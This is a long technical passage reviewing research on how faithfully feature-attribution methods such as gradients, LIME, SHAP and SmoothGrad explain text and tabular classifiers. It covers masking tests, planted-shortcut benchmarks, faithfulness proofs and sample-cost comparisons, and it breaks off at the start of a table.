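The order was largely reversed on confidence indication. For each input, the researchers subtracted the attributions for the other classes from those for the predicted class, then used logistic regression to predict the network's confidence from the difference. Because BERT is nearly always confident, they repeated the test on a sample balanced across confidence levels. In the balanced test on e-SNLI, the average error for BERT was 0.158 using Shapley value sampling and 0.259 using the plain gradient with an L2 norm. For the LSTM on the same data, it was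 0.131 using Shapley value sampling, 0.145 using LIME and 0.195 using the plain gradient.

Atanasova and colleagues had expected this, because explainers that alter the input compute their scores from changes in the network's confidence. That can't be the whole reason, because averaged gradient times input measures no such changes, yet it predicted the CNN's confidence better than any other explainer on film reviews and tweets. Its scores have signs, unlike those of the L2 version, and a sum of signed contributions is a natural guide to how strongly the evidence favours a class.

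### Signed and unsigned scores

The top methods in the masking test all used an L2 norm, which is never negative, so their scores were unsigned. LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling produce signed scores, as does averaging signed slopes. The main result may therefore reflect the difference between unsigned and signed scores as much as the difference between gradients and other methods.

Atanasova and colleagues blame the averaging, conjecturing that a mean over so many numbers smooths out the differences between words, while the L2 norm amplifies them. Their own table counts against this, because the averaged plain gradient is a mean over just as many numbers and scores within 0.6 points of the L2 version in all nine combinations.

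Guided backpropagation on BERT is an even closer comparison. It differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and BERT's main layers use a smoother function called GELU, so the two methods should produce the same slopes. With an L2 norm, their scores are nearly identical on all three datasets. But with averaging, they are 53.43 and 37.98 on e-SNLI, 67.68 and 49.32 on film reviews, and 57.56 and 39.20 on tweets. If the slopes are the same and both methods average them, the most likely remaining difference is that the plain gradient lost its signs before averaging.

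This is an inference, but ordinary software would produce that difference. Captum, a library of explainers, returns absolute values for the plain gradient unless the user switches this off. In the earlier example, positive and negative slopes cancelled, which put "dull" below "the". With absolute values, the means are 3 for "dull" and 1 for "the", so "dull" ranks higher again, as it does with the L2 norm.

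LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling give each word a single number from the start, so cancellation inside a word can't explain their poor results. Signs affect these methods differently, by determining whether a word that opposes the prediction ranks at the top or the bottom.

Signed attributions should have an advantage here. For example, an invented classifier adds 2 points for "great", 2 for "funny" and −3 for "dull", and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. A review with all three words scores 1. Masking words in signed order removes "great" first, which lowers the score to −1 and flips the prediction. Masking in unsigned order removes "dull" first, which raises the score to 4, and the prediction flips only when all three words are masked.

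The advantage disappears if the attributions explain the wrong class or the sorting runs in the wrong direction. A signed ranking then masks the opposing words first and the supporting ones last. An unsigned ranking is largely unaffected by either error.

Some of the published scores look as if something like this happened. An uninformative ranking should do about as well as random order, but nine of the 27 scores for LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling are more than four points worse than random. When words were masked in the order given by Shapley value sampling, the tweet CNN's F1 started at only 0.73 but still averaged about 0.65 over the masking. Yet the same explainer agreed well with the words people had marked, scoring 0.789 against 0.573 for random scores. It is strange that the network lost so little when the words that carry the sentiment were masked first. Occlusion's results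 are also odd, because it masks words much as the test does.

Another possible explanation is that the shared random row is too low for some of the networks. The test also uses correct labels, so when a prediction is wrong, masking the words that support it can raise F1 and make a faithful signed ranking look bad. The paper states that the attributions for human agreement explain the correct class, but it doesn't state which class they explain in the masking test, whether any explainer took absolute values, or how many masks LIME used. The code is public, in the xai-benchmark repository on the research group's GitHub page, CopeNLU. Rerunning it for every explainer, first with absolute values and then with signed scores, would show how much of the gradient methods' lead comes from the signs.

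### A test with planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) varied several of these settings on networks whose decisive words were known. They added special tokens to some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the second, a token counted only if another token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens decided the label.

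The researchers then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. On texts that all contained it, these networks reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while networks trained on the original data were right only half the time. So nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label, and a faithful explainer should rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranks that those tokens fill.

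The table gives the average precision over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. The LIME results are for the version that replaces words with the "unknown word" token.

| Explainer | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient, signed average | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 100 masks | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.83 | 0.85 |

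For BERT, this supports the main finding of 2020. The plain gradient with an L2 norm found nearly every planted token, and LIME did well but was clearly behind. Bastings and colleagues also tried the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, and got the same precision as with the L2 norm. An L1 norm ranks words exactly as an average of absolute slopes would, so averaging itself is harmless. The difference between 0.98 and 0.42 comes from letting positive and negative slopes cancel.

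The mistake had already affected later work. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues cited the 2020 study when they chose a signed average, and found planted single tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. Their choice was understandable, because the averaged plain gradient does as well as the L2 version in the 2020 scores.

For the LSTM, the ranking is the opposite of the one from 2020. LIME with 3,000 masks beat the L2 gradient in eight of the nine settings and tied in the other, and even signed gradient times input did far better than the L2 gradient. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

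LIME's scores were signed in this study too, and it did well. Bastings and colleagues had made sure that positive scores meant support for the prediction, reversing a ranking where necessary. Signed scores therefore don't put a method at a disadvantage when their direction is correct, at least in this kind of test. But the study didn't test LIME with absolute values, so it can't isolate the effect of the sign on LIME. It also used a single trained copy of each network, and a planted token that fully determines the label is easier to identify than the mixed evidence in an ordinary review.

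The choice of gradient method mattered as well. Integrated Gradients, which the 2020 study left out, reached a precision of at most about 0.66 on BERT, with the mask token as its baseline and logits as the score. With a baseline of zero, its precision was 0.44, the same as gradient times input, even with 1,000 steps. This is probably because BERT normalises the embeddings before its first layer, which cancels most of the effect of shrinking them all towards zero.

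### Computing costs and LIME's number of masks

The gradient methods' other advantage was cost. Atanasova and colleagues reported it in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The table gives their figures for BERT, with the multiple of the plain gradient's cost in brackets:

| Explainer | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 53,900 | 662,000 | 49,300 |
| Occlusion | 633,000 (12) | 80.5 million (122) | 586,000 (12) |
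| LIME | 239,000 (4) | 498 million (752) | 28.2 million (572) |
| Shapley value sampling | 17.8 million (330) | 3 billion (4,532) | 12.9 million (262) |

The absolute figures can't be literal counts of operations, since a single pass through BERT takes many millions of multiplications. The ratios are more believable, because occlusion requires more computation on long texts, as expected for a method that runs the network about once per token.

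If the ratios are right, they also suggest how many masks LIME used. On e-SNLI, LIME used less than half as much computation as occlusion, which needs about 28 runs for a text of average length. That would leave LIME with around ten masks, far too few to separate the effects of 27 words. On tweets, LIME used 48 times as much computation as occlusion, which would mean around 1,000 masks. LIME also came closest to the gradient on tweets, with a gap of only 2.9 points. Bastings and colleagues found that going from 100 masks to 1,000 improved LIME's precision, especially on longer texts or more complex shortcuts, while going to 3,000 added little.

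The same pattern appears across all three networks. In five of the nine combinations, LIME used at most 1.4 times as much computation as occlusion and trailed the plain gradient by an average of 19 points. In the other four, it used at least six times as much, and the average gap was 8 points. This is only suggestive, because three of those four are the film reviews, where the gradient methods had smaller leads over all the other methods. A shortage of masks can't explain the results for Shapley value sampling, which used more than 20 times as much computation as occlusion on every dataset with BERT and still did worse than LIME on all three.

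## Why an exact gradient can beat an estimated surrogate

If a classifier is differentiable and its features are continuous, the gradient is the best linear approximation of the score very close to the input, and one backward pass computes it exactly. A surrogate explainer that samples close to the input has to estimate the same slopes from a limited number of queries. For example, LIME probably used too few masks on some texts in the 2020 study, while the plain gradient needed no sampling.

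### Getting the signs right

Potyka and colleagues turned the claim about the best linear description into definitions and proofs. They use the probability of a class as the score s(x). An attribution is locally qualitatively faithful if its signs are right near the input. For every input there must be some distance ε > 0 such that, when feature i alone changes by less than ε,

- aᵢ > 0 implies that the score rises when xᵢ rises and falls when xᵢ falls
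- aᵢ < 0 implies the reverse.

The attribution is globally qualitatively faithful if this holds for changes of any size. A stronger version also requires that any feature with aᵢ = 0 have no effect on the score.

Global faithfulness is often impossible. Suppose a classifier detects anomalies with s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), where x is a measurement's deviation from its normal value. At x = −0.5 the score is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, but raising it to 1 increases the score to about 0.73, so no single attribution sign is right for both changes. Even the local guarantee can cover only a very small range. At x = −0.01, a negative sign is correct only for increases of less than 0.02.

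Writing g for the gradient, Potyka and colleagues prove three propositions about signs:

1. If s is differentiable, g is locally qualitatively faithful.
2. If s is also monotonic, so that no feature raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, g is globally qualitatively faithful.
3. If another attribution a is locally qualitatively faithful to a differentiable s, then aᵢ > 0 implies gᵢ ≥ 0, and aᵢ < 0 implies gᵢ ≤ 0.

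Proposition 1 follows from the definition of a slope. The slope gᵢ is the limit of (change in score)/t as the change t in feature i shrinks to zero. If that limit is positive, the ratio is positive for every small enough t, so the score moves in the same direction as the feature. The same reasoning in reverse proves Proposition 3.

Potyka and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that a qualitatively faithful method never gives a feature the opposite sign to the gradient. They conclude that every such method is "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient, which is too strong. Their basic definition places no condition on features with zero attribution, so an attribution of all zeros satisfies it. Their stronger definition rules out this case, but the gradient can fail it too. For example, the score 1/(1 + exp(−x³)) always increases with x, but its gradient at x = 0 is zero.

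### Getting the sizes right

Quantitative faithfulness asks the attribution to predict how much the score changes. For a change h = (h₁, …, h₍d₎) in the features, write

s(x + h) = s(x) + a₁·h₁ + … + a₍d₎·h₍d₎ + e(h),

where e(h) is the error of the prediction. The attribution is locally quantitatively faithful if e(h)/‖h‖ goes to zero as h does, where ‖h‖ is the length of the step. An error that merely shrinks to zero would prove nothing, because any list of numbers achieves that: with a small enough step, both the actual change and the predicted change are tiny. The error has to vanish faster than the step.

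Two more propositions follow for a differentiable score:

4. An attribution a is locally quantitatively faithful if and only if a = g.
5. For any other attribution, the gradient's error becomes negligible in comparison, so that e_g(h)/e_a(h) goes to zero.

The proof of Proposition 4 is short. The gradient meets the condition because the condition is the definition of differentiability. Now suppose that some list a meets it too, and change feature i alone by t. Both lists describe the same new score, so

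gᵢ·t + e_g = aᵢ·t + e_a, and therefore aᵢ − gᵢ = (e_g − e_a)/t.

Both errors vanish faster than t, so the right-hand side goes to zero. The left-hand side doesn't depend on t, so it must be zero. The same holds for every feature, so the two lists are identical.

Potyka and colleagues omit a condition from Proposition 5. The result holds along any fixed direction in which the two lists, a and g, predict different changes. But if a differs from g only in the first feature, a step in the second feature alone gives both lists the same error, so the ratio stays at 1.

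The function s(x) = x² at x = 3 shows both the strength and the narrowness of these results. The gradient is 6. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution of 9 divided by the distance of 3.

| Change in x | Actual change in score | Size of error, slope 6 | Size of error, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.0599 | 0.0001 | 0.0299 |
| −0.1 | −0.59 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
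| −1 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| −3 | −9 | 9 | 0 |

Making the step ten times smaller divides the gradient's error by 100 but the surrogate's error by only about 10. If the step instead takes x all the way to zero, the surrogate's slope of 3 is exact and the gradient is off by 9 points.

Potyka and colleagues admit that one could measure a feature's impact in other ways. Their definition of quantitative faithfulness is so close to the definition of a gradient that Proposition 4 follows almost directly. The proposition is useful because it makes clear that the gradient is the only right answer only for someone who wants a linear prediction of the effect of very small changes.

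### SmoothGrad and a form of LIME have the same target

A surrogate explainer can aim at nearly the same thing. In their 2021 paper on SmoothGrad and LIME, Agarwal and colleagues define a continuous version of LIME, C-LIME, which keeps the linear fit but draws its altered inputs from a normal distribution centred on x. It has no bins, no distance weights and no penalty on the size or number of coefficients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and if both methods use the same noise, their expected outputs are identical:

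expected SmoothGrad = expected C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(z, s(z)).

Here z is a randomly altered input, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(z, s(z)) is the vector of covariances between each feature and the score. If the noise is independent across features and has variance σ² in each, the weight on feature i is cov(zᵢ, s(z))/σ².

For C-LIME this is the textbook formula for regression, where a slope is a covariance divided by a variance. For SmoothGrad the proof uses Stein's lemma, which relates the covariance to the average gradient when the noise is normal:

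cov(z, s(z)) = Σ × (average of the gradient at z).

With one feature, the lemma is an integration by parts. The normal density p has the derivative p′(z) = −(z − x)·p(z)/σ². Moving the derivative from s to p gives

average of s′(z) = ∫ s′(z)·p(z) dz = −∫ s(z)·p′(z) dz = ∫ s(z)·(z − x)·p(z) dz / σ² = cov(z, s(z))/σ².

The boundary terms drop out because p falls to zero quickly. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the classifier, so someone who can only query the classifier can still measure its average slope.

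In the saturation example, s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), noise with σ = 1 brings the sum below the ceiling in about 24% of the noisy copies of the input. Both slopes are 1 for those copies and 0 for the rest, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge on (0.24, 0.24). The plain gradient is (0, 0). *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the plain gradient as the limit of SmoothGrad as σ shrinks to zero.

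The theorem doesn't cover LIME as most people run it, with masks that switch words or superpixels on and off, because its proof needs normally distributed noise and these masks contain only 0s and 1s. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, changes the result less. Agarwal and colleagues' formula for the penalized case implies that a penalty of strength λ multiplies every expected coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ) when the noise is independent, which shrinks the attributions without changing their order.

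Where the theorem applies, SmoothGrad can't be more faithful than C-LIME in principle, because both estimate the same numbers. Any advantage has to come from how quickly and accurately each method estimates them.

### How many samples each needs

A backward pass returns d slopes at once, while a query returns a single score. The difference shows up in Agarwal and colleagues' bounds on the number of samples n that bring each method within ε of its expected output with probability at least 1 − δ:

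SmoothGrad: n ≥ C × (G/ε)² × ln(d/δ)

C-LIME: n ≥ C × d × ln(d/δ) / m².

G is the largest gradient the classifier can have, m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ², and C is an unspecified constant that can differ between the two lines. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 500, holding everything else fixed and ignoring δ, multiplies ln d by 2.7 and d ln d by 135. In practice, G and ‖x‖ often grow with the number of features, so neither method scales exactly by these factors.

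These bounds give sample sizes that are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough, because the bounds can be loose. The one that Tan and colleagues derive for ordinary LIME with masks contains the factor 2⁸ᵈ, which alone is about 10⁴⁸ for 20 superpixels. But 20 superpixels have only about a million possible masks, and running the model once on each would give the exact answer.

A linear model gives a firmer comparison. Take a score with 500 features,

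s(x) = w₁·x₁ + … + w₅₀₀·x₅₀₀ + b.

One backward pass gives all 500 weights exactly, and averaging more gradients adds nothing because they are all the same. A plain least-squares fit with an intercept has 501 unknowns, and each query supplies one equation. With 500 queries, infinitely many linear models with different weights reproduce every score perfectly. With 501 queries, the fit recovers the weights exactly, provided no query repeats information from the others. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as two queries, so the surrogate takes about 250 times as much computation to get the same answer.

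Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem for optimisation without access to derivatives in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. The simplest method, finite differences, nudges each feature in turn and divides the change in the function by the size of the nudge. It needs one function evaluation per feature plus one at the starting point, and fewer evaluations cannot guarantee any accuracy in general.

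Estimating a gradient from random directions can take many more samples. One popular method measures the slope along N random directions, multiplies each slope by its direction and averages the results. Berahas and colleagues show that even for a linear function of d features, the method's typical error relative to the true gradient is √((d + 1)/N). With 500 features and 501 samples, the error is as large as the gradient itself, and reducing it to 10% takes 50,100 samples. With the same number of samples, C-LIME does better on a linear model because it uses least squares to solve for all the weights together.

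Finite differences also make gradients available to people who can't see inside the network. Potyka and colleagues computed the gradients of their neural networks from outputs alone, with two runs per feature. A table with 30 columns needs only 60 runs, but a photograph has far too many values for this method, so the backward pass is the only practical way to get a slope for each one.

### Convergence in practice

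Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on small neural networks with 10 units in each hidden layer. The networks classified simulated data (2 features), Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy (15 features) and visits to an online shop (11 features). On all three datasets, the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations grew closer as the number of samples increased. They were practically the same by about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds suggest.

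They also compared each input's explanation with those of ten very close neighbours. SmoothGrad's explanations differed less between neighbours than C-LIME's and levelled off sooner, at around 200 samples. This fits the theory, since C-LIME has the noisier estimate. But these experiments barely test whether the gap widens as d grows, because they use at most 15 features. For the bankruptcy data, even 100 samples provide about six for each of the 16 coefficients.

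Both methods converged faster with smaller σ, contrary to the bounds. The C-LIME bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. Convergence was also slower when they stopped training early, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

Ordinary LIME can behave far worse than C-LIME. Tan and colleagues used it to explain an image network's predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, running it ten times on each with different random seeds. At LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. The index is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. This instability comes from how LIME weights the masks. With 20 superpixels, a mask that removes one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that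 removes half has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random masks nearly always remove about half, so almost every query contributes next to nothing to the fit, and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero.

Tan and colleagues propose sampling masks close to the full image from the start, which has the same limit as LIME and gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks. At that kernel width, though, the stability may mean very little. By their formula, each superpixel stays on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), so 2,000 masks would almost never remove anything, and the method would be fitting a linear model to copies of the unchanged photograph. The comparison is more meaningful at wider kernels, where LIME also became more stable but still needed more masks than their method.

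Sampling noise also affects surrogate explanations of models without a usable gradient. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest of 500 trees, trained on breast cancer data. LIME listed five features each time, but only three features appeared consistently.

### The logistic-regression test and its target

In Potyka and colleagues' test on logistic regressions, the gradient's ranking of features matched the weights perfectly, LIME's came close, and SHAP's had little relation to them. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because weights are sensitivities, while SHAP estimates contributions.

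In one example from Potyka and colleagues, a model that predicts diabetes gives body mass index a weight of 2.855, the second largest, yet SHAP gives it a score of −0.006 for the first patient in the test data. A patient whose body mass index is slightly below average should get a score like this, although Potyka and colleagues describe SHAP's scores as looking "quite random". Raising the patient's body mass index would raise the predicted risk, but its present value lowers the risk a little compared with the average patient.

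Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object to using weights as the correct answer for this reason. Before comparing, they convert everything to contributions by multiplying LIME's coefficients by the feature values and adding the average contribution back to SHAP's scores. In their comparison, SHAP beat LIME on tabular data and on images of handwritten digits, where SHAP's cosine distance from the truth was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253.

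Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) provide a closer comparison in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. They also used logistic regressions, and their 20 datasets appear to include the same three, but they took weight times input as the correct answer. The table compares their rank correlations with those of Potyka and colleagues.

| Dataset | LIME, against weights | SHAP, against weights | LIME, against weight × input | SHAP, against weight × input |
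|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.976 | 0.166 | 0.775 | 0.856 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | −0.073 | 0.810 | 0.898 |
| Breast cancer | 0.986 | 0.272 | 0.811 | 0.833 |

SHAP goes from far behind LIME to slightly ahead on all three. The change of target probably explains most of this, but the studies also differ because Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues trained their own models, explained the log-odds instead of the probability, and ignored signs when ranking.

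SHAP's lead doesn't extend to their other datasets. Across all 20, LIME averaged 0.497 and SHAP 0.396. When they scaled the numeric columns differently, which hardly affected the models' accuracy, the averages became 0.315 for LIME and 0.618 for SHAP. One likely reason is that weight times input measures contributions from zero, which scaling moves, whereas SHAP measures them from the average of its background examples. In columns that hold only 0 or 1, for example, a 0 contributes nothing by the first measure and usually something by the second. The same explainers can therefore rank differently under two definitions of contribution.

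Neither study of contributions included a gradient method. Gradient times input would have matched weight times input perfectly, because the gradient of the log-odds is the list of weights. The plain gradient would have lost its perfect score wherever the largest weights and the largest contributions belonged to different features.

### Neural networks without a known answer

Potyka and colleagues also trained neural networks with five hidden layers of eight units on the same datasets. These networks have no weights that could serve as the correct answer, so the researchers measured how well each explainer's ranking agreed with the gradient's:

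| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Time for gradient | Time for LIME | Time for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.905 | 0.256 | 0.24 ms | 9.60 ms | 603 ms |
| Banknotes | 0.837 | 0.260 | 0.32 ms | 33.33 ms | 178 ms |
| Breast cancer | 0.938 | 0.297 | 0.28 ms | 18.46 ms | 3,168 ms |

LIME comes close to the gradient but takes roughly 40 to 100 times as much computing time. This is good evidence that someone who wants local slopes has little reason to use LIME on a small differentiable model. The comparison isn't evidence that SHAP is unfaithful, and Potyka and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation is hard to interpret here.

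### Where the argument stops applying

The propositions guarantee accuracy for small enough steps but don't specify how small. Potyka and colleagues think the gradient's reputation for noisy explanations comes from discrete data such as words and whole-number pixel values, and that an explanation should change abruptly if the classifier does. The second point is reasonable, but in the SmoothGrad experiments, gradients changed sharply under invisible noise that left the classification unchanged. If a gradient is accurate only for changes too small to see, it may be exact and still give the user almost no information about the photograph.

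Many users ask about larger changes. A rejected applicant may want to know what would happen with $5,000 more income, and the slope at their current income may not predict that. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the sampling distribution to suit the size of change that matters to the user. They found that surrogates fitted with noise of a given σ tended to be most accurate over distances somewhat larger than σ, so choosing σ takes some testing.

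For text, the theory applies only to the embeddings. A classifier such as BERT has an exact gradient with respect to each word's embedding, but no other word's embedding is infinitesimally close, and masking a word replaces its embedding with a quite different one. The best explainers in the 2020 study also took the L2 norm of each word's gradient, which discards the signs. A single unsigned number per word can't satisfy either of Potyka and colleagues' definitions of faithfulness, so their propositions can't explain why those explainers did well on the masking test.

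The sample counts can also overstate how hard the surrogate is to fit. If only 10 of the linear model's 500 weights are nonzero, methods that look for sparse solutions can recover them from far fewer than 501 queries. In compressed sensing theory, the number of queries needed grows roughly as k × ln(d/k) for k nonzero weights out of d, which is about 39 here before a constant factor. LIME's Lasso step relies on the same kind of sparsity, so it helps less with a neural network whose output depends on many features.

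Grouping features reduces the number of unknowns. A photograph with 150,528 colour values might have 50 superpixels, so a linear surrogate would need only 51 coefficients. The explanation is coarser, though, because the surrogate describes the effect of removing whole patches and can't distinguish the pixels within them.

Text classifiers benefit from the same reduction. A 27-token example from e-SNLI has more than 20,000 embedding values in BERT, but LIME needs only 28 coefficients, one for each token and an intercept. The amount of computation in the 2020 study implies only about ten masks, fewer than the number of coefficients. On the film reviews, however, the same calculation implies about 5,000 masks for 836 coefficients, and LIME still trailed the plain gradient by 10 points on BERT. A shortage of equations can't explain that gap, although sampling noise may have contributed.

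## How the choice of test can decide the winner

A faithfulness test can also favour an explainer because both change the input in the same way. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) make this idea precise in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by treating eight explainers, some of them gradient-based, as versions of one procedure.

### Eight explainers as local approximations

The procedure looks for a simple function g, here a linear one, that stays close to the classifier's score s over some neighbourhood of the input:

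g* = the g with the smallest average loss(s, g) over altered inputs z from the neighbourhood.

The coefficients of g* are the attribution. The neighbourhood and the loss still have to be chosen. The loss can be the squared difference between the scores of s and g, or the squared distance between their slopes, which Han and colleagues call gradient matching.

| Explainer | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
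|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds normal noise | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds normal noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Shrinks the whole input by a factor very close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with most weight on small changes | Scores |
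| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with the Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | Sets one random feature to zero | The fall in the score |

SmoothGrad is the easiest case to check. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so gradient matching picks the list of slopes with the smallest average squared distance from the model's slopes at the noisy inputs. That list is their average, which is what SmoothGrad reports. For Integrated Gradients, the slope is with respect to the shrinking factor, so the chain rule multiplies the model's slope for each feature by that feature's value. LIME and KernelSHAP fit almost by definition, since they already minimise a weighted squared error.

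The framework doesn't cover guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or LRP. It also doesn't cover gradient methods that drop the signs of the slopes, because a linear function with no negative weights can't reproduce a model that has negative weights. Those methods include the best explainers in the 2020 text study, which all used unsigned scores.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No linear function can match a curved score everywhere, and Han and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

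For s(x) = x² with x between 0 and 3, the best straight line is 3x − 1.125, which is off by 1.125 at x = 0, 1.5 and 3. So d is 1.125 if loss is the absolute error. The gradient at x = 3 gives the line 6x − 9, which is almost exact near x = 3 but off by 9 at x = 0.

The proof takes the input at which the explanation has its largest error. That error is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case error available. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to this one, so it also contains an error of at least d.

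This theorem is weaker than its name suggests. In the proof, the second neighbourhood is chosen after the explanation is known, specifically to make it fail, and the bad input may be one that nobody would ask about. The theorem also doesn't show that another explainer would do better there. It rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, but one explainer could still win every test that researchers run.

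### Setting features to zero or adding noise

The experiment accompanying the theorem is more informative. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units each on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy from 20 country-level features, such as gross domestic product and immunisation rate. They explained 100 test predictions with seven of the eight explainers, leaving out C-LIME. Then they altered the k features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed. A good explainer should give unimportant features the lowest scores, so altering them should hardly change the prediction.

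When the features were set to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When normal noise was added to the features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The results were consistent when the top features were altered instead, and on a second dataset, about home-equity loans.

Two gradient-based explainers therefore grouped with LIME and occlusion. The experiment separates explainers that measure contributions from those that measure sensitivities, and the same split can occur with a linear model. In the earlier investment example, setting one investment to zero lowers the total by its contribution of $105,000, and setting the other to zero lowers it by $10,000. Changing those amounts by $100 moves the total by $105 and $1,000, respectively. Zeroing therefore favors the ranking by contribution, and small noise favors the ranking by sensitivity,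 even though the model is exactly linear and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it.

Something similar probably happened here. The network's squared error on the test data was only 16% lower than a linear regression's, so the relationship it learned may be close to linear. Han and colleagues also found consistent results across all their models, including the linear regression. So the experiment is good evidence that the type of change decides the winner, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why.

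For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, plain gradients or C-LIME because these recover the weights of a linear model, whereas the other methods recover the weights times the input. For binary data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. Their advice for continuous data is sensible for someone who wants to know how sensitive the output is to each feature, but the other methods better suit someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed.

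### The attribution that minimises infidelity

For infidelity, we can work out exactly which attribution wins. If Δ = s(x) − s(x − I) is the fall in the score after a random change I, the metric is

infidelity(a) = E[(Iᵀa − Δ)²],

where E means the average over the random changes and Iᵀa is the fall that the attribution a predicts, a₁·I₁ + … + a₍d₎·I₍d₎. This is an average of squares, so it has the shape of a bowl, and its lowest point is where all its slopes are zero. The slope with respect to aᵢ is 2·E[Iᵢ(Iᵀa − Δ)]. Setting all d slopes to zero gives

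E[IIᵀ]·a = E[I·Δ], and therefore a* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·(s(x) − s(x − I))].

Here IIᵀ is the table of all products Iᵢ·Iⱼ. Its average must have an inverse, which it lacks if, for example, some feature never changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, write the same solution as a weighted average of Integrated Gradients. The gradients drop out of the solution because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning its attributions add up to Δ.

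The formula for a* is ordinary least squares. It fits a linear model without an intercept to the metric's own altered inputs, so the winner is a surrogate explainer. Different changes produce different winners, several of them familiar:

| Changes used by the metric | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny nudge to one feature at a time | Plain gradient |
| Normal noise on all features | The common target of SmoothGrad and C-LIME |
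| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion, divided by the feature's value |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with the Shapley weights | Shapley values, divided by the features' values |

Yeh and colleagues prove the results for the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values, and the result for noise follows from the covariance formula in the previous section. They also design new explainers by choosing new kinds of change, such as removing square patches from a photograph, and minimising infidelity for them. An explainer designed for square patches is bound to score well on infidelity when the test removes the same patches, so a good score on that test is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

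With enough samples, a surrogate that uses the infidelity metric's input changes and fitting method will score at least as well on it as any gradient-based explainer. If a gradient-based explainer scores better than the surrogates in a comparison, those surrogates must have had too few samples, used different input changes or been fitted differently.

The attribution that scores best on a metric isn't always a sensible explanation. In the interaction example, s(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), suppose the metric removes each of the eight possible sets of features equally often. The formula gives a* = (1.875, 1.875, 1.375), with an infidelity of 0.70, compared with 1.125 for the Shapley values and 2.25 for the plain gradient. Yet x3 adds exactly 1 to the score in every combination, and a* assigns it 1.375, while the other two attributions correctly assign it 1. The fit overstates x3's contribution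 because that reduces its total error on the interaction between x1 and x2.

The guarantee also doesn't cover deletion tests, which use only the order of the features. In this example, the best deletion order removes x3 before the second of the interacting features, but a* ranks x3 last. A perfectly matched surrogate can therefore lose a deletion test.

### When a test is itself an explainer

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that deletion tests are circular. A deletion test changes some features and records the effect, which is also how occlusion computes an attribution. If the test deletes only one word, the two calculations are the same. They conclude that such tests measure how similar two attribution methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

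They tried to make each of three explainers win by changing the test. Their classifier was a BERT model for the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, and the explainers were:

- leave-one-out, which is occlusion by deleting a word
- Marg, which replaces a word with the alternatives that BERT considers likely and averages the results
- HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens, the blanks that fill up short texts.

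Each test altered 20% of the words. The table gives the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability:

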